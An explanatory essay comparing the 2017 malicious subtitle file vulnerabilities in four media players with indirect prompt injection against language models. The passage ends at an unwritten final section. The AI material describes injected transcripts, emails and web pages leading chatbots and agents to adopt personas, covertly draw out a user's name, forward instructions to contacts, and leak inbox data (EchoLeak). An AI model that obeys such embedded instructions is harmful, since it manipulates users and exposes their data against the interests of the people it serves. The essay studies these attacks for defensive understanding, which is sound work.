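# Malicious subtitle files and indirect prompt injection: how far the comparison holds

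## Subtitle files, parsers and the text a language model reads

A subtitle file is a file that a media player reads alongside a film to show the dialogue on screen. *Hacked in Translation* (2017), a notice from the Israeli security company Check Point, announced that attackers could use doctored subtitle files to take control of a viewer's device through four popular media players. Indirect prompt injection is a newer attack that targets language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These models often work on text that neither their developer nor their user wrote, such as web pages, emails and transcripts. An attacker who can write to that text can include instructions in it, and the model may follow them.

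Both attacks deliver hostile content to a program or model through a file or text that looks ordinary. How much more they have in common depends on what the program or model does with the text.

### What a subtitle file holds

Anyone can write or edit a file in SubRip (SRT), the most widely supported subtitle format, using Notepad. *SubRip Subtitle format (SRT)*, an entry in the Library of Congress' catalogue of digital formats, lists four components for each caption: a sequence number, start and end times to the millisecond, one or more lines of text, and a blank line. Under "functionality beyond normal rendering", the entry lists "None known". An SRT file contains no picture or sound, and usually sits beside the video under the same name.

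The library found little or no formal documentation of the SRT format and describes it as "not well standardized". No standard specifies the character encoding (which bytes stand for which letters), so a program that opens an SRT file has to guess it. A rarer variant puts each subtitle's number on the same line as its times. Some files also use tags from HTML, the markup language of web pages, for bold, italics, underlining and colour, but not all players apply them.

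Other formats do much more. Check Point counted over 25 formats in use. The company's full technical account, *Hacked in Translation* (Herscovici and Gull, 2024), is dated July 2017 but was posted seven years later. It adds that some formats are binary and others textual, and that few are well documented. SAMI, a Microsoft format from 1998 that closely resembles HTML, allows images inside the file. SSA lets an author define several styles and refer to them from each caption. ASS files can carry an entire font. MicroDVD times captions by video frame rather than in hours, minutes and seconds, as SRT does.

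The web has its own caption format, WebVTT, which the standards body W3C based on SRT. W3C's current draft, *WebVTT* (2026), describes a file made up mainly of cues, which are pieces of text tied to a time interval. The file can also hold comments, style sheets, chapter titles, or structured data for other software to read at set moments in the video. The software that opens the file determines which of these uses applies. The term "subtitle file" therefore covers anything from a typed list of lines to a package of text, layout, pictures and data, though viewers see much the same text at the bottom of the screen either way.

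### Parsers, and two ways they fail

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out its structure. To read an SRT file, it has to find where one caption stops and the next begins, turn digits into times, and separate the words from any tags. It also has to cope with mistakes. W3C deliberately made its rules for reading WebVTT looser than its rules for writing it. If an author forgets the blank line between two cues, the parser still produces both, because viewers would rather have the captions.

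For most subtitle formats, Herscovici and Gull found no shared parsing library, so each developer had to write their own parser. They add that "inevitably, things go wrong." They describe several stages of code in VLC, one of the most widely used players, all of which process input chosen by whoever wrote the subtitle file. The first module recognises text formats from a list of nineteen entries and handles only their different timing conventions. It passes each caption to a decoder, which makes a fallback version without tags or styling and another that keeps the fonts and alignment. The last stage draws the letters. SSA and ASS captions instead go through a decoder from a separate project.

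One possible failure is a memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. In languages such as C, a program reserves a block of memory for incoming text, and the programmer has to check that the text fits. Without that check, an over-long line overwrites whatever is next to the block. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who controls the overflowing text can sometimes change the values that determine which code runs next, and so gain access to the machine through a caption. W3C warns implementers that over-long lines, and numbers too large for the space a program allots them, are dangers of "any text-based format". Singer (2017), in *Add Security and Privacy Considerations section*, proposed nearly the same wording to the WebVTT group in January 2017, four months before Check Point went public about the media-player flaws.

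In script injection, a program runs text as code when its developer meant it only to display that text. The program's memory stays intact. On the web this is usually called cross-site scripting. A site copies text that a stranger typed into one of its pages without cleaning it, and the next visitor's browser runs the script hidden in it. A player whose interface is built with web technology can make the same mistake with captions. WebVTT has no scripting of its own, and W3C asks developers not to give players a way to run scripts found inside a caption file. It also forbids a file's style sheets from fetching anything over the network, because such a request could reveal to an outsider that someone was watching a particular video and how far in they were.

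In the official registration of the WebVTT file type, Pfeiffer, Pieters and colleagues (2019) write that the files "pose no immediate risk" unless they contain sensitive information, but software that processes them wrongly can leak information or permit cross-site scripting. On this account, the danger lies in the program that reads the file, and a careful enough program could open any caption file safely.

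David C describes these faults more generally in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C classes memory overflows and cross-site scripting as examples of a recurring problem in which a system mishandles data and instructions, so that it executes an attacker's data as instructions. The best-known example is SQL injection, where text from a web form becomes part of a database command.

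Such systems lack a data/instruction boundary, an enforced separation between text that a program processes as data and text that it follows as instructions. Databases can have this boundary if the programmer uses parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

### How documents reach a language model

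A language model reads a single sequence of text, called its context window, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Apart from what the model learned in training, anything that influences its answer must be in that sequence.

The context window combines text from several people. The developer's text usually comes first, as a system prompt that gives instructions in ordinary language about the model's role and manner. The user's question follows, along with any earlier questions and answers. The rest is retrieved content, such as pages, files, emails or tool results that a system fetches for the model. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, the system uses the question to search a separate collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the context window. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks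 on machine learning that this lets an operator change the information available to the system without retraining the model.

NIST illustrates the process with an imaginary financial assistant that its developer has instructed to be helpful and brief. A user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, gets a figure, and then asks about its operating cash flow. The system searches its stored documents and finds two, an announcement of quarterly results and a set of accounts. Their text is added to the context window, along with the system prompt, both questions and the first answer, and the model uses all of this to answer. The user did not write the two documents and may never look at them.

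A developer can put labels around documents to show where they start and stop, but the labels are part of the same text sequence. According to NIST, many weaknesses of these applications arise because data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. David C goes further, saying that the model itself does not distinguish between the two and that there is only "next token". Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions over stray commands in a document, but this tendency is weaker protection than a database engine that cannot run a parameter as a command. It is less clear whether anyone can build a real boundary into such a system.

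The consequences depend on what the model can do besides write. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or run programs. The software around the model carries out the action specified in its output and adds the result to the context window, and the model then produces the next step. Each result is also retrieved content, so an agent keeps taking in outside text throughout a long task.

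Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for AI that can plan, adapt over tasks of many steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight", which would leave out a chatbot that only looks things up. For security, an agent's tools matter at least as much as its independence. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Where an agent operates also matters. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, rates agents that deal with public channels as more exposed to untrusted input.

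### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the overriding instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads while working for someone else. This attacker only has to alter something the system will fetch, and can do so without an account on the system or any contact with the user.

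David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve the application. The recruiter wanted the model to assess the CV, but the hidden line steers the assessment.

David C's own definition starts with developers, who combine their instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. On this reading, the application already has the flaw when it ships, and the attacker only exploits it. NIST's wording emphasizes the attack. Both descriptions fit the same events, but they differ on who must act.

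People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" for getting a model to violate its safety policies, and "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. An injection may aim at a jailbreak, but it may equally aim to steal data or misuse a tool without involving any forbidden topic. They list documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results as carriers for indirect prompt injection, and a film's subtitles would fit that list.

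### One caption, two readers

Suppose a mother in a film says to her son, "Close the door behind you." In the SRT file, this line is caption 212, set to appear 20 minutes and 4 seconds into the film and disappear two seconds later.

A media player's parser reads the number, converts the two times and takes everything up to the blank line as the caption. The decoder checks for tags and finds none. The player draws the letters at the start time and clears them two seconds later. A viewer understands that somebody wants a door shut, but that meaning has no effect on the player at any stage. The player would follow the same steps if the sentence were in Finnish or gibberish. Its behaviour depends on the form of the entry: the length of the line, the bytes that encode it, whether it contains tags, and the digits in the times.

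Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the film. The system fetches the same file, perhaps removes the cue numbers and timestamps, and copies the dialogue into the context window along with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The line about the door becomes a few tokens among many thousands. The summary depends mainly on what the words mean, because the model has to work out from them that the son is leaving and on what terms. A missing blank line or a broken tag will seldom change the summary much.

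The line is also grammatically an order, though that doesn't affect how the player handles it. The model has to infer from the surrounding text that one character is speaking to another and not making a request to the assistant, because no enforced marker separates the two. The inference is easy with a line like this one, and the summary will either mention the son's departure or leave it out. But an attacker targeting the model would use the meaning of the words to interfere with that inference, while an attacker targeting the player would manipulate the form of the file. A caption written to mislead a model could therefore pass through a player with no security flaws and appear on screen as an odd bit of dialogue.

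## What went wrong in four media players in 2017

The four players were VLC, Kodi, Popcorn Time and Stremio. Herscovici and Gull named them in Check Point's notice of 23 May 2017 but held back the technical details because some of the developers were still working on fixes. Their full account first appeared on the company's research site on 8 July, after the fixes were out. It describes several unrelated faults. An attacker could exploit each fault with a hostile subtitle file or an archive disguised as one, but the players failed at different points, and the attack on Kodi did not use the captions themselves.

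### Popcorn Time displayed captions as web content

Popcorn Time streams films over BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file. It was popular for watching pirated films. The original program disappeared under pressure from the Motion Picture Association of America, and other groups then released their own versions.

The program's interface is essentially a web page, built with NW.js, a framework for writing desktop programs in the same languages as websites. An ordinary browser keeps a page's scripts away from the rest of the computer, so a script that an attacker inserts into a page can steal what is on that page but can't normally start other programs. NW.js deliberately removes this restriction because a desktop program may need to open files or run other software.

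Popcorn Time inserted each caption's text into the page without removing any code from it, which allowed script injection. On a website, the damage would usually have been limited to the page. Herscovici and Gull point out that in Popcorn Time, an injected script could also run commands on the computer. They demonstrated this by opening the calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attack works.

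The user only had to start a film for the attack to work. Popcorn Time automatically fetched subtitles from a single site, OpenSubtitles, and took the file that the site's ranking recommended. The researchers could get their own upload recommended. The fault was in the display code, which treated the caption as part of the page, even though the parser could find the caption and its times correctly.

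### Stremio removed scripts but not imitations

Stremio resembled Popcorn Time in design and used the same subtitle site, but its developers had guarded against scripts by filtering all text before displaying it. The filter removed any markup that wasn't on a list of harmless markup. When Herscovici and Gull tried the method that had worked on Popcorn Time, a broken image appeared and no code ran.

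The filter allowed harmless markup, including pictures and links, which the researchers used in a caption to copy a banner familiar to viewers. Stremio sometimes showed this banner to ask for support, with a button to close it. A viewer who tried to close the copy instead followed a link to a page outside the filter. Stremio gave that page the same access to the computer that Popcorn Time gave its own page.

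As designed, the filter removed markup that could run code, but it left markup that could mislead a person. This was the only attack on the four players that depended on what a caption meant to someone, though the viewer rather than the program misread it.

### Kodi trusted a file name and an archive

Kodi is a media centre, a program that plays films, music and television on devices from desktop computers to smart TVs. Small add-on programs handle its subtitles. The user opens a menu that lists files from a site such as OpenSubtitles and picks one.

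The names in that list came from the people who uploaded the files. Kodi's add-on put each name in an internal address, next to other details of the download, without checking that it was only a name. Herscovici and Gull found that an uploader could use the name to change those details, including where Kodi fetched the file from.

Kodi also accepted subtitles in zip archives. Each file in an archive has a path that gives the folder it belongs in. Kodi added this path to the name of its own temporary folder without checking that the result was still inside that folder, so an archive could make Kodi write files elsewhere on the disk. This flaw, a type known as path traversal, is catalogued as CVE-2017-8314. The researchers used it to replace Kodi's subtitle add-on with their own version, which Kodi would later run as if it were the original.

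Martijn Kaijser, the Kodi project's lead, similarly described the problem as one of malicious zip files. It did not depend on the captions' wording, or even on whether Kodi could display them.

### VLC had memory-safety bugs

VLC's flaws were in the code that reads subtitles. In C, a piece of text in memory ends with a marker, and code that processes the text has to stop there. If it misses the marker, it continues into whatever the program has stored next. Herscovici and Gull noticed that VLC's subtitle code often tracked its position manually instead of using C's standard text functions, and that it could run past the end of the text in several places.

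They found some of these places by reading the code and others by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered files and records the ones that crash it. The fuzzer soon found a fault in VLC's function for JACOsub, a subtitle format with commands that can shift the timing of captions, pause the clock or include other files. VLC supported only some of the format's commands, and it crashed in the code for skipping the rest.

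Three of the four numbered flaws let VLC read memory that did not belong to the caption. CVE-2017-8310 was in the decoder, where VLC interprets font tags, while CVE-2017-8312 and CVE-2017-8313 were in the JACOsub function. A hostile file could use them to crash the player, and possibly to read leftover data, but not to take it over. Taking over the player required a flaw that also let the researchers write to memory. They found one, CVE-2017-8311, in the JACOsub function's handling of colour and font commands, and used it to run their own code on 64-bit Ubuntu 16.04, a Linux system.

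VLC also runs on Windows, macOS, phones and televisions. Herscovici and Gull note that each platform arranges memory differently, which affects an attack. Although the flaw was in shared code, a file that took over one machine would not necessarily have taken over another. The flaws in Popcorn Time and Stremio did not depend on how memory was arranged.

### Four players, one parser bug in the strict sense

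| Player | Class of flaw | What the player trusted | What the user had to do | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn Time | Script injection | Caption text, as part of a web page | Start a film | Ability to run commands on the computer |
| Stremio | Imitation of the interface | Pictures and links in captions | Play a film with the subtitles and click on a false banner | Ability to run commands on the computer |
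| Kodi | Path traversal, together with an unchecked file name | The uploader's file name and the paths in an archive | Choose an entry in the subtitle menu | Ability to overwrite files, including a Kodi add-on, and so run code |
| VLC | Memory-safety bugs | The length and ending of text in captions | Open a film with the hostile subtitle file | A crash or a view of stray memory from three bugs, and code execution from the fourth |

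Strictly speaking, only VLC had a bug in its subtitle parser. Kodi is a borderline case because its faults were in code that parsed an address and an archive, neither of which is a subtitle format. Popcorn Time and Stremio could read a caption without error and still give its author control.

The phrase "malicious subtitles" therefore describes how an attack is delivered, not a type of flaw. Herscovici and Gull identified the root cause as the large number of subtitle formats and the different ways players handled them. This explains VLC's bugs well but the other players' bugs less well, since Popcorn Time converted subtitles to plain SRT before displaying them and was still open to attack. With a single, well-documented format, VLC would not have needed its JACOsub function, but Popcorn Time could still have put unfiltered text into a web page.

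### Which version of VLC held the fixes

Public records disagree about which version of VLC first contained the repairs. The dated changes to its code settle most of the question.

Herscovici said that Check Point contacted VLC's developers on 5 April 2017 (Kerner, 2017, *Check Point Discovers Media Subtitle Vulnerability Impacting Millions*). By the next afternoon, the developers had added three fixes to the 2.2 branch, the version of the code used for VLC's stable releases at the time. One fix changed a single line to correct the fault in the colour and font commands (Beauzée-Luyssen, 2017, *subtitle*). Check Point's researchers wrote another, a patch for the decoder (Livneh, 2017, *subsdec*).

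Roséen (2017) wrote the fix for CVE-2017-8313, in *demux/subtitle*, on 20 February, six weeks before Check Point got in touch. But the developers had not copied it from the main branch to the 2.2 branch, and Check Point's researchers pointed this out.

VideoLAN, the non-profit organisation behind VLC, finalised version 2.2.5.1 on 7 April (VideoLAN, *Tag 2.2.5.1*, 2017) and announced it on 12 May (VideoLAN, *VLC 2.2.5.1*, 2017). Neither text mentions subtitles. The announcement lists problems with video on AMD graphics cards and distorted sound on some systems, and adds that the release "improves overall security". Leaving out the subtitle flaw avoided alerting attackers while other players were still vulnerable, but it also gave users little reason to update quickly.

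The fix for CVE-2017-8312 took longer to release. Beauzée-Luyssen wrote it on 28 April, but it reached the 2.2 branch only on 18 May, too late for version 2.2.5.1. His fix for another overflow that Check Point had reported followed the same dates. Both fixes came out in version 2.2.6. VideoLAN's *Tag 2.2.6* (2017) is dated 24 May, the day after Check Point's notice, and mentions two security issues in reading JACOsub files.

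| Flaw | Effect | Severity score | Repair reached the 2.2 branch | First release with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-8310 | Reads outside a caption's memory | 5.5 | 6 April 2017 | 2.2.5.1 |
| CVE-2017-8311 | Writes outside a caption's memory; code execution | 7.8 | 6 April 2017 | 2.2.5.1, perhaps incomplete |
| CVE-2017-8312 | Reads outside a caption's memory | 5.5 | 18 May 2017 | 2.2.6 |
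| CVE-2017-8313 | Reads outside a caption's memory | 5.5 | 6 April 2017 | 2.2.5.1 |

Much of the confusion comes from version 2.2.5. Debian's *CVE-2017-8311* and *CVE-2017-8313*, entries in the Linux distribution's security tracker, both describe flaws affecting versions "before 2.2.5". That cannot be right if they refer to the code in VideoLAN's *Tag 2.2.5* (2017), which dates from 3 February, before anyone had written fixes for these flaws. The security fixes in that version concern audio and video formats. The entries probably refer to 2.2.5.1. NVD's *CVE-2017-8310*, from the US government's vulnerability database, fits the dates better because it lists 2.2.5 as affected.

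It is also doubtful whether 2.2.5.1 fully repaired the most serious flaw. Thomas Zander, who maintained the VLC package for the FreeBSD operating system, compared it with 2.2.6. In *svn commit*, Zander (2017) noted that 2.2.6 added checks in several places in the subtitle code, and thought 2.2.5.1 might not have solved the problem completely, contrary to Check Point's notice. Herscovici and Gull's July account gives this suspicion some support, because it describes two separate overflows under CVE-2017-8311 and the one-line change of 6 April deals with only one of them. The further overflow that Beauzée-Luyssen corrected in May may be the other, although Debian (2017) lists "heap buffer overflows", in the plural, under CVE-2017-8312.

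In practice, VLC users needed version 2.2.6. Debian's list of changes for that version, dated 25 May, covers all four CVE numbers. Gentoo's *VLC* (2017), an advisory from another Linux distribution, lists every earlier version as vulnerable and gives upgrading as the only remedy.

VideoLAN was more dismissive at the time. "The VLC bug is not exploitable," it told the news site TorrentFreak (*Malicious Subtitles Threaten Kodi, VLC and Popcorn Time Users, Researchers Warn*, 2017), adding that VLC 2.2.5 had fixed the first big issue and that 2.2.6 would fix two small ones. The demonstration on Ubuntu shows that the bug could be used to run code, so the comment is wrong if VideoLAN meant that this had never been possible. TorrentFreak took the comment to mean that the bug was no longer exploitable, which is easier to defend because the main fix had been available for eleven days.

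### How the other players handled disclosure

Check Point followed responsible disclosure, telling the developers about the flaws and giving them time to fix them before it published. Some did not finish in time. Kerner reported on 23 May that updated players were available, but on that day Kodi had not yet released its fix, and Popcorn Time had not put all of its fixes into the stable version.

Popcorn Time had known about the problem the longest. The team behind its best-known successor told TorrentFreak that it had found a fix several months earlier, after the researchers approached it. It planned to release the remaining changes in version 0.3.11 later that day. The team still trusted OpenSubtitles, but said it would now clean all subtitle files, including any that users added.

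The developers of Butter, a closely related project, had made a similar fix in February and complained that Check Point had never contacted them. They wanted "responsible disclosure" to "actually mean something". When several groups maintain their own copies of a program, warning one group does not warn the others, and announcing a flaw in one version can expose users of another.

Kodi released version 17.2 on 24 May. In Neowin's *Kodi 17.2 release fixes subtitle attack exploit*, Kaijser confirmed that Check Point had contacted the project before publishing and urged all users to install the update. It lacked several add-ons, including those for live television. Softpedia's *Kodi 17.3 Security Update Patches Infamous Subtitle Hack, Ubuntu 14.04 LTS Crash* (2017) reported that the project restored them almost at once in 17.3, so users who had promptly installed 17.2 had to update twice. By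 30 May, a press release on Herscovici and Gull's work announced that all four developers had fixed the flaws and that Stremio also had a new version.

### How serious the flaws were

Security databases rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, based on how an attacker reaches a flaw, what the victim has to do and how much harm can follow. Rapid7 (2017), a security company, lists CVE-2017-8311 at 7.8 (high) and CVE-2017-8310 at 5.5 (medium). The 7.8 rating is based on the assumption that an attack is easy and could completely compromise the data and programs within reach, but needs some action from the user.

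The same severity score can reflect different harms. The 5.5 for CVE-2017-8310 reflects only the risk of a crash, even though the description also mentions reading data beyond the caption's memory. NVD's *CVE-2017-8312 Detail* also gives a flaw 5.5, but because an attacker could read private data, not because they could stop the player from working.

Kodi's score is the most misleading of the set. *CVE-2017-8314* (2017), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 5.5, the same as bugs that could at worst crash VLC or leak some of its memory. The entry accurately describes a flaw that lets an archive write files anywhere on the disk, but the researchers used it to overwrite a file that Kodi would run. They gained as much as they did in VLC with a flaw rated 7.8. The system scores each flaw separately, so a score can miss the more serious attacks that the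 flaw makes possible.

Herscovici and Gull give no catalogue numbers for the flaws in Popcorn Time and Stremio, so the scores do not cover them. Ranking the 2017 flaws by score alone would put VLC first and leave out Popcorn Time's, which was arguably the easiest to exploit because the viewer only had to press play.

The scores also do not account for how the file reaches the viewer. Herscovici and Gull called the subtitle attack one of the most "zero-resistance" vulnerabilities of recent years, whereas the 7.8 rating is for an attack that requires the user to take part. The two descriptions are compatible because the score covers only the flaw in the player, and opening a file counts as taking part. Check Point's claim covers the whole route to the viewer, including players that fetched a file automatically.

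Its claim that an attacker could take "complete control" of any device needs more qualification. According to Gentoo, code from a hostile subtitle file would run with the player's privileges, and Herscovici told Kerner much the same about VLC's permissions. This is serious on a typical home computer, because a player can usually open any file its user can, including documents and photographs. But controlling the whole system would require either another flaw or a player running with administrator rights.

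### How many people were at risk

Herscovici and Gull estimated that about 200 million media players were vulnerable. The security vendor that published the estimate did not explain how it arrived at the figure, and its notice also listed attack signatures for use in security products. The vendor did report more than 170 million downloads of VLC's latest version and nearly 40 million monthly Kodi users, which add up to roughly that total.

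These numbers measure different things. The number of downloads doesn't show how many players are installed, because one person may download VLC several times, install it on several machines or delete it a week later. Many people also have both VLC and Kodi. It is also unclear what the VLC figure covers. Check Point's notice attributes it to a single version, released in June 2016, while Kerner describes it as downloads on Windows alone. The June 2016 version was no longer the latest by 23 May, since VideoLAN had announced 2.2.5.1 on 12 May.

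The figures also grew as Check Point repeated them. On 23 May, the company had no estimate for Popcorn Time but thought it "safe to assume" that the player had millions of users. A week later, the press release on Herscovici and Gull's findings put the number in the tens of millions. The July account gave VLC "over 180,000,000 users", where the earlier figure had been 170 million downloads.

A total in the tens of millions or higher is still plausible, because VLC and Kodi were both very widely used. But the number counts people who had a vulnerable player, and far fewer were ever likely to load a hostile subtitle file. Someone who used VLC only for home videos, or watched films without subtitles, added to the total but faced almost no risk from these flaws.

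There is no sign that criminals had used the method. Herscovici told Kerner that Check Point had analysed millions of public subtitles and that, as far as it could tell, nobody had tried the attack yet. Schick (2017), writing for IBM two days after the disclosure, also reported no evidence of real attacks. Check Point's search could have missed files that were sent to a single victim or had since been deleted, and it could not cover attacks made after publication. It is still the best evidence available from the time, and the company had good reason to report any attack it found.

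Check Point's researchers made the only hostile subtitle files known from the case, but some coverage gave a different impression. Mic's *Hackers are hiding viruses in Kodi, Popcorn Time and other pirated movie* described attacks as already under way and repeated the figure of 200 million users at risk.

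## How retrieved text diverts a language model

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger added instructions to the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT to summarise the video. ChatGPT followed the instructions and took on a joke persona. The persona was only a demonstration, like the calculator in the Popcorn Time test.

### A transcript gave ChatGPT a new persona

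Like a subtitle file, a YouTube transcript holds the words of a video in order. The video's owner can edit it, and the wording doesn't have to match what anyone says on screen. Rehberger's video was a 30-second advertisement for a class he had taught, and its soundtrack contained none of the text he added to the transcript.

ChatGPT could not read the transcript on its own, so it relied on VoxScript, a third-party plugin that fetched video transcripts and descriptions. When the user asked for a summary, the plugin returned the transcript, which joined the developer's instructions and the user's request in the context window. Rehberger's lines were at the end of the transcript, so they were probably among the last things the model read before it answered.

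The user had asked for a summary, but the chatbot took on a new name and told jokes. Someone who had only watched the video would have had little reason to connect the jokes with the transcript, which most viewers never open.

In VLC, a malicious caption made the program's own code malfunction. But VoxScript fetched the right text and passed it on intact, and ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT failed by acting on sentences in a document that the user had only asked it to summarise.

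In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger wrote that the owner of such a transcript "takes control of the chat session". A second test suggests that this control was patchy. For the article *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Avram Piltch, the editor of Tom's Hardware, asked ChatGPT several times to summarize Rehberger's video. The added text took effect in only about 20% of his attempts, and even then ChatGPT usually added a joke to its summary without adopting the persona.

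Piltch also edited the transcripts of some of his site's own videos. He could get ChatGPT to end a summary with a joke or some song lyrics, but not to print a particular phrase, use emojis or abandon the summary. ChatGPT never followed inserted instructions when it used Video Insights, another plugin that read YouTube videos, or either of two plugins for PDF files. Piltch could not tell whether those plugins had better security or he had failed to find wording that worked.

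A language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, whereas the media player Popcorn Time would treat the same caption as part of its web page every time. One failed attempt against a model therefore reveals little about whether the next will succeed.

### Greshake and colleagues described the wider problem

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had covered only direct prompt injection, so the paper set out the routes by which hostile text could reach a model. A search could retrieve it from a web page, it could arrive by email, or the user could copy and paste it.

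They tried the idea in three settings. The first was a mock assistant built on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, open pages, handle email, look up contacts and keep notes. The tools returned only prepared material and could not reach any real system. In one test, a hostile email made the assistant send the same instructions to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the assistant saved part of the hostile text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, which made the text take effect again.

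The researchers also tested a second setting, a real product:Vicrosoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. The Edge browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers could test hostile pages stored on their own computer. These pages made Bing Chat give false summaries, avoid answers based on *The New York Times*, and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

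Text on one page instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but gave no method. In a session where a researcher played a journalist, the chatbot moved from the weather to the user's plans and then to their work. Once it had a name, it invented an exclusive online community and urged the user to follow a link. The attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the details, whereas an attacker targeting VLC had to determine exactly which bytes would change the program's behaviour.

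The third setting was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Instructions in a software package could influence its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs.

These tests showed that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, partly because each conversation depended on the user's replies. They did report that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They put no hostile text on public pages, to avoid harming anyone, so they did not test whether a real search would retrieve it.

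They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, though they thought it a "grey area" whether these amounted to a new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts could steer these models. Their new finding was that a stranger could deliver the prompt. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. Rehberger's transcript records a test of the plugins, and researchers later found serious flaws in Copilot as well.

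### EchoLeak needed no click

One of the earlier flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot still required the user to click a link. A hostile email could make Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and put it in that link, and clicking sent the information to the attacker. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a later paper by Rehberger, a researcher discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

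The security company Aim Security announced EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use it to make Copilot send out potentially valuable information from a person or organisation without any action by the user.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US government's NVD gave it 7.5, or high, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both assumed that the attack was easy to carry out over a network, needed no help from the user and could expose a great deal of data. Microsoft also assumed that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, whereas NVD assumed neither. VLC's worst flaw was scored 7.8 on the assumption that a user would have to open something.

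The record shows no sign that criminals used EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate it and that its technical impact would be total, but listed exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment three days after the announcement, when evidence of attacks might not yet have surfaced. The entry was unchanged in November 2026.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything and avoided the confusion over versions that VLC's users faced in 2017. But the fix took much longer than VLC's first fixes, which were in place the day after Check Point got in touch. Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft needed about five months to fix it, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, called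 this "on the (very) high side". The flaw's novelty may explain some of the delay, because it took time to find the right teams to deal with it.

### Hostile instructions are rare on the public web

Researchers wrote all the hostile text in these cases. To find out what other people were writing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots of two to three billion pages each, rather than its own search index. It published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*.

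The search first used software to find phrases typical of prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection tend to contain examples of it.

Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some came from website owners who wanted to add context to summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others would have deleted the files on a user's computer if an agent had obeyed them. Google thought the destructive instructions were unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

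News coverage of the study often led with Google's finding that its malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers. The increase could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Google counted text found on pages, not attacks on working systems, and the archive does not cover most social media.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague measured how common injections are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through two services that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. These are minimum figures, because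 a search for known phrases misses instructions in unfamiliar wording.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
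| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Fewer than one in a thousand aimed to steal data. Many of the others came from website owners who objected to AI companies collecting their material. It is debatable whether a request not to train on a biography counts as hostile, but the request uses the same weakness as an attack, because the owner hopes that a model will follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

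The people writing this text also differed from the subtitle attacker, who would upload a file to somebody else's site. Khodayari and colleagues attributed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data to the website's own operator, and less than 2% to users leaving comments or posts. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. A few templates accounted for most of the text, which suggests widespread copying. The researchers tested such injections on 13 models, which seldom followed them.

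### Fake websites asked AI agents for money

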